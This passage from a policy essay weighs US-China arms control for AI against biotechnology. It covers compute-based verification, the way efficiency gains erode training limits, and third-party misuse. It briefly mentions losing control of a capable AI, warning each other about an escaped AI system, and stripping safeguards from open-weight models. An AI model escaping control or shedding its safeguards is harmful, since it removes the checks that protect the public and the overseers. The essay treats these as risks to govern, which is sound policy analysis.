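Washington might one day offer to relax the restrictions in return for limits on dangerous AI models. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control depends on concessions of this kind. But a government that believes it can slow its rival without slowing itself has little reason to make the trade. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. American officials may therefore expect better terms later, but if he is wrong, they will have less to offer by the time they want a deal.

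### How AI differs from genetic engineering

AI and genetic engineering differ on most of the points that have mattered in past agreements, although people often discuss them as if rival governments would find them equally hard to restrain.

| | Advanced AI | Enhanced viruses | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | Very large, for armies and whole economies | Vaccines and possibly a weapon | Very small |
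| Visibility | Large data centres, though their work is hidden | Small laboratories that resemble lawful ones | Few laboratories buying unusual materials |
| Number of actors | A few companies at the frontier, many close behind | Many laboratories | Very few, because of the cost |
| Shared danger | Possibly extreme, but governments disagree | An epidemic that crosses borders | Possibly extreme, though some scientists doubt it |

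The main obstacle to an agreement on AI is how much a country could gain from the technology. A country that gave up enhancing viruses would lose some vaccine research, while one that gave up advanced AI might lose a large part of its future economic growth and the military advantages that come with it. In the payoff model, G and B are very high for AI, so c must also be very high before a pause looks attractive.

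Training a leading AI model is easier to detect than virus research. A company may use 100,000 or more specialised chips to train one. With cooling, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, would draw about 150 megawatts, as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the data centres and their power lines, whereas a virus laboratory can fit on one floor of a hospital.

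The small number of actors also makes AI easier to restrain at first, because only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models. But other companies can catch up by "distilling" a stronger model, which means training their own on its answers. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this. Some developers, including most leading Chinese ones, also publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it, much as scientists may be unable to recall a gene drive after releasing it into wild mosquitoes.

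AI and mirror life seem most alike in that both might endanger their makers. If a company lost control of a very capable AI, or made a mirror bacterium that escaped, its own country would suffer with everyone else. But biologists who were excited about mirror life changed their minds and stopped, while AI companies resumed training after their accidents in July. Stopping would have been harder for the companies, which had products, investors and competitors, than it was for the biologists, who gave up a distant ambition.

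The lack of limits in the AI talks is weak evidence about whether the two governments could ban mirror organisms, because they would lose almost nothing by giving those up. It is better evidence about whether they could agree to a broad pause on genetic engineering, which would also require them to forgo medicines and industries they want.

### How monitoring computing power would work

An AI agreement could rely on counting chips, much as past agreements relied on counting missiles. Training an advanced model takes so much calculation that in practice it requires a lot of specialised hardware. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make.

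Monitoring would start with chip makers reporting how many chips they had made and who had bought them. Owners would register any large group of connected chips, which in MIRI's draft means a group with the computing power of about 16 H100 chips or more. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check serial numbers, and intelligence agencies could look for unregistered sites by their electricity use and heat.

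Inspectors would need to check how AI chips are being used as well as count them, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to do this. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several at once. But companies have not yet built or thoroughly tested much of the equipment, so governments could not rely on it if they signed an agreement now.

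To let inspectors check a training run, for instance, a data centre could keep a sealed record of its calculations. The inspectors would choose a few at random and repeat them on a computer that both governments trusted. If the results matched, they would have some evidence that the record was accurate without seeing the whole model. Chips could also enforce a limit by not connecting to a group larger than the agreement allowed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers agreements that would use such hardware.

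Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join biotechnology in their "dead zone". Limits on computing power might keep AI out of it, because they apply to the size of a training run rather than its purpose. A well-designed device on a chip could disclose only whether a run had exceeded the limit, whereas inspectors in a biology laboratory would learn its secrets.

The politics of the supply chain are less promising. The companies that could count the world's best chips are in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Beijing would be relying on an American company's sales records and on factories in Taiwan, which it claims as its own. China is also developing chips that do not depend on those companies. Bessent observed, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese firms have ordered few of the American chips they can still buy under licence. Chinese commentators had predicted to Asia Times that tighter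 curbs would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. An agreement that covered Chinese factories would need China's own production records and some way to check them.

### How efficiency weakens the limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive every year. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, and their colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

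Suppose that rate continued, and a country secretly wanted a model as good as one that takes a trillion trillion calculations today. An H100 chip might do about 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

| Years from now | Calculations needed, compared with today | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of them | 29 days | 5 years |
| 2 | One eighth | 4 days | 7 months |
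| 4 | One sixty-fourth | 11 hours | 4 weeks |

*Illustrative values, assuming that the chips themselves do not improve.*

To do this quickly today, a country would need a data centre large enough to be noticed. In four years, it could use two servers in a cupboard. An inspectorate that reliably found every group of 1,000 chips would then be almost useless against this violation.

The table probably exaggerates how fast this would happen. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gains came from methods that help large models much more than small ones, and that small models had improved far more slowly than people had assumed. If that remains true, a cheat with a few hidden chips would benefit less from new methods than a company with a huge data centre. But distillation might help the cheat more than better training methods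 would, since a small model can copy abilities that a larger one needed far more computation to acquire.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those in ordinary offices and university departments. They could instead ban research into more efficient methods, as MIRI proposes. Inspectors would then face the same problem they have in virology. A researcher can work out a useful idea in a notebook and test it on a modest computer, and the same idea might make a hospital's software cheaper to run.

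Computing limits are therefore best suited to a temporary pause. They might hold for a few years while researchers worked on safety, and a government that detected a breach would have time to respond if the violator still needed months to train its model. A permanent ban would depend increasingly on whether the two countries wanted to keep it. Mirror organisms will probably also become cheaper and easier to make, but at present nobody can make one.

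### A danger from third parties

American and Chinese officials find it easier to discuss terrorists and criminals than their own programmes. Bessent's agenda for the September talks reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. AI could help these actors make biological weapons, which both governments have already renounced under the Biological Weapons Convention.

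R. David Edelman has taken part in unofficial US-China talks on AI for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he discusses the two countries' shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. The February NTI-CACDA statement also raised the biological risks.

Cyberattacks will probably come first on the official agenda, because they have already happened. Reuters reported before the September talks that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring attacks directed by AI, and had suggested asking American and Chinese companies to police themselves and share information. But both governments' intelligence agencies hack foreign computers, and neither government would welcome a rule that made this harder. They could agree to warn each other about an escaped AI system without agreeing on much else.

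Biological misuse looks like a better subject for an actual rule. Neither government admits to wanting biological weapons, and an epidemic started by a terrorist could reach both countries. The two governments could require AI companies to test whether new models would give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and to withhold any that would. Each could impose the rule under its own law, so American officials could describe it as a domestic measure rather than global governance.

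China would have to give up more than the United States under that rule, even though it might seem neutral. Leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, and openness is central to China's strategy for spreading its AI abroad. Safeguards can work reasonably well in an American model that runs only on its maker's computers, but a user who downloads a Chinese model can remove its safeguards. Beijing might still accept the rule for the few models that fail the tests, especially if Washington stopped treating openness itself as a threat.

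The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as serious help. If they shared detailed tests, each might learn which biological dangers worried the other most, and a careless exchange could give a weapons programme new information. They could start by sharing only general methods and whether a model had passed. Bessent's plan to exchange ways of testing models before release would be a natural starting point, if the dialogue includes biologists as well as computer scientists.

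AI-enabled misuse by third parties is the most likely subject for a joint US-China rule on biology, because each government could adopt such a rule without first disproving the other's suspicions about its military laboratories. The rule would not settle those suspicions, and Trump's proposal to use AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention has not settled them either.
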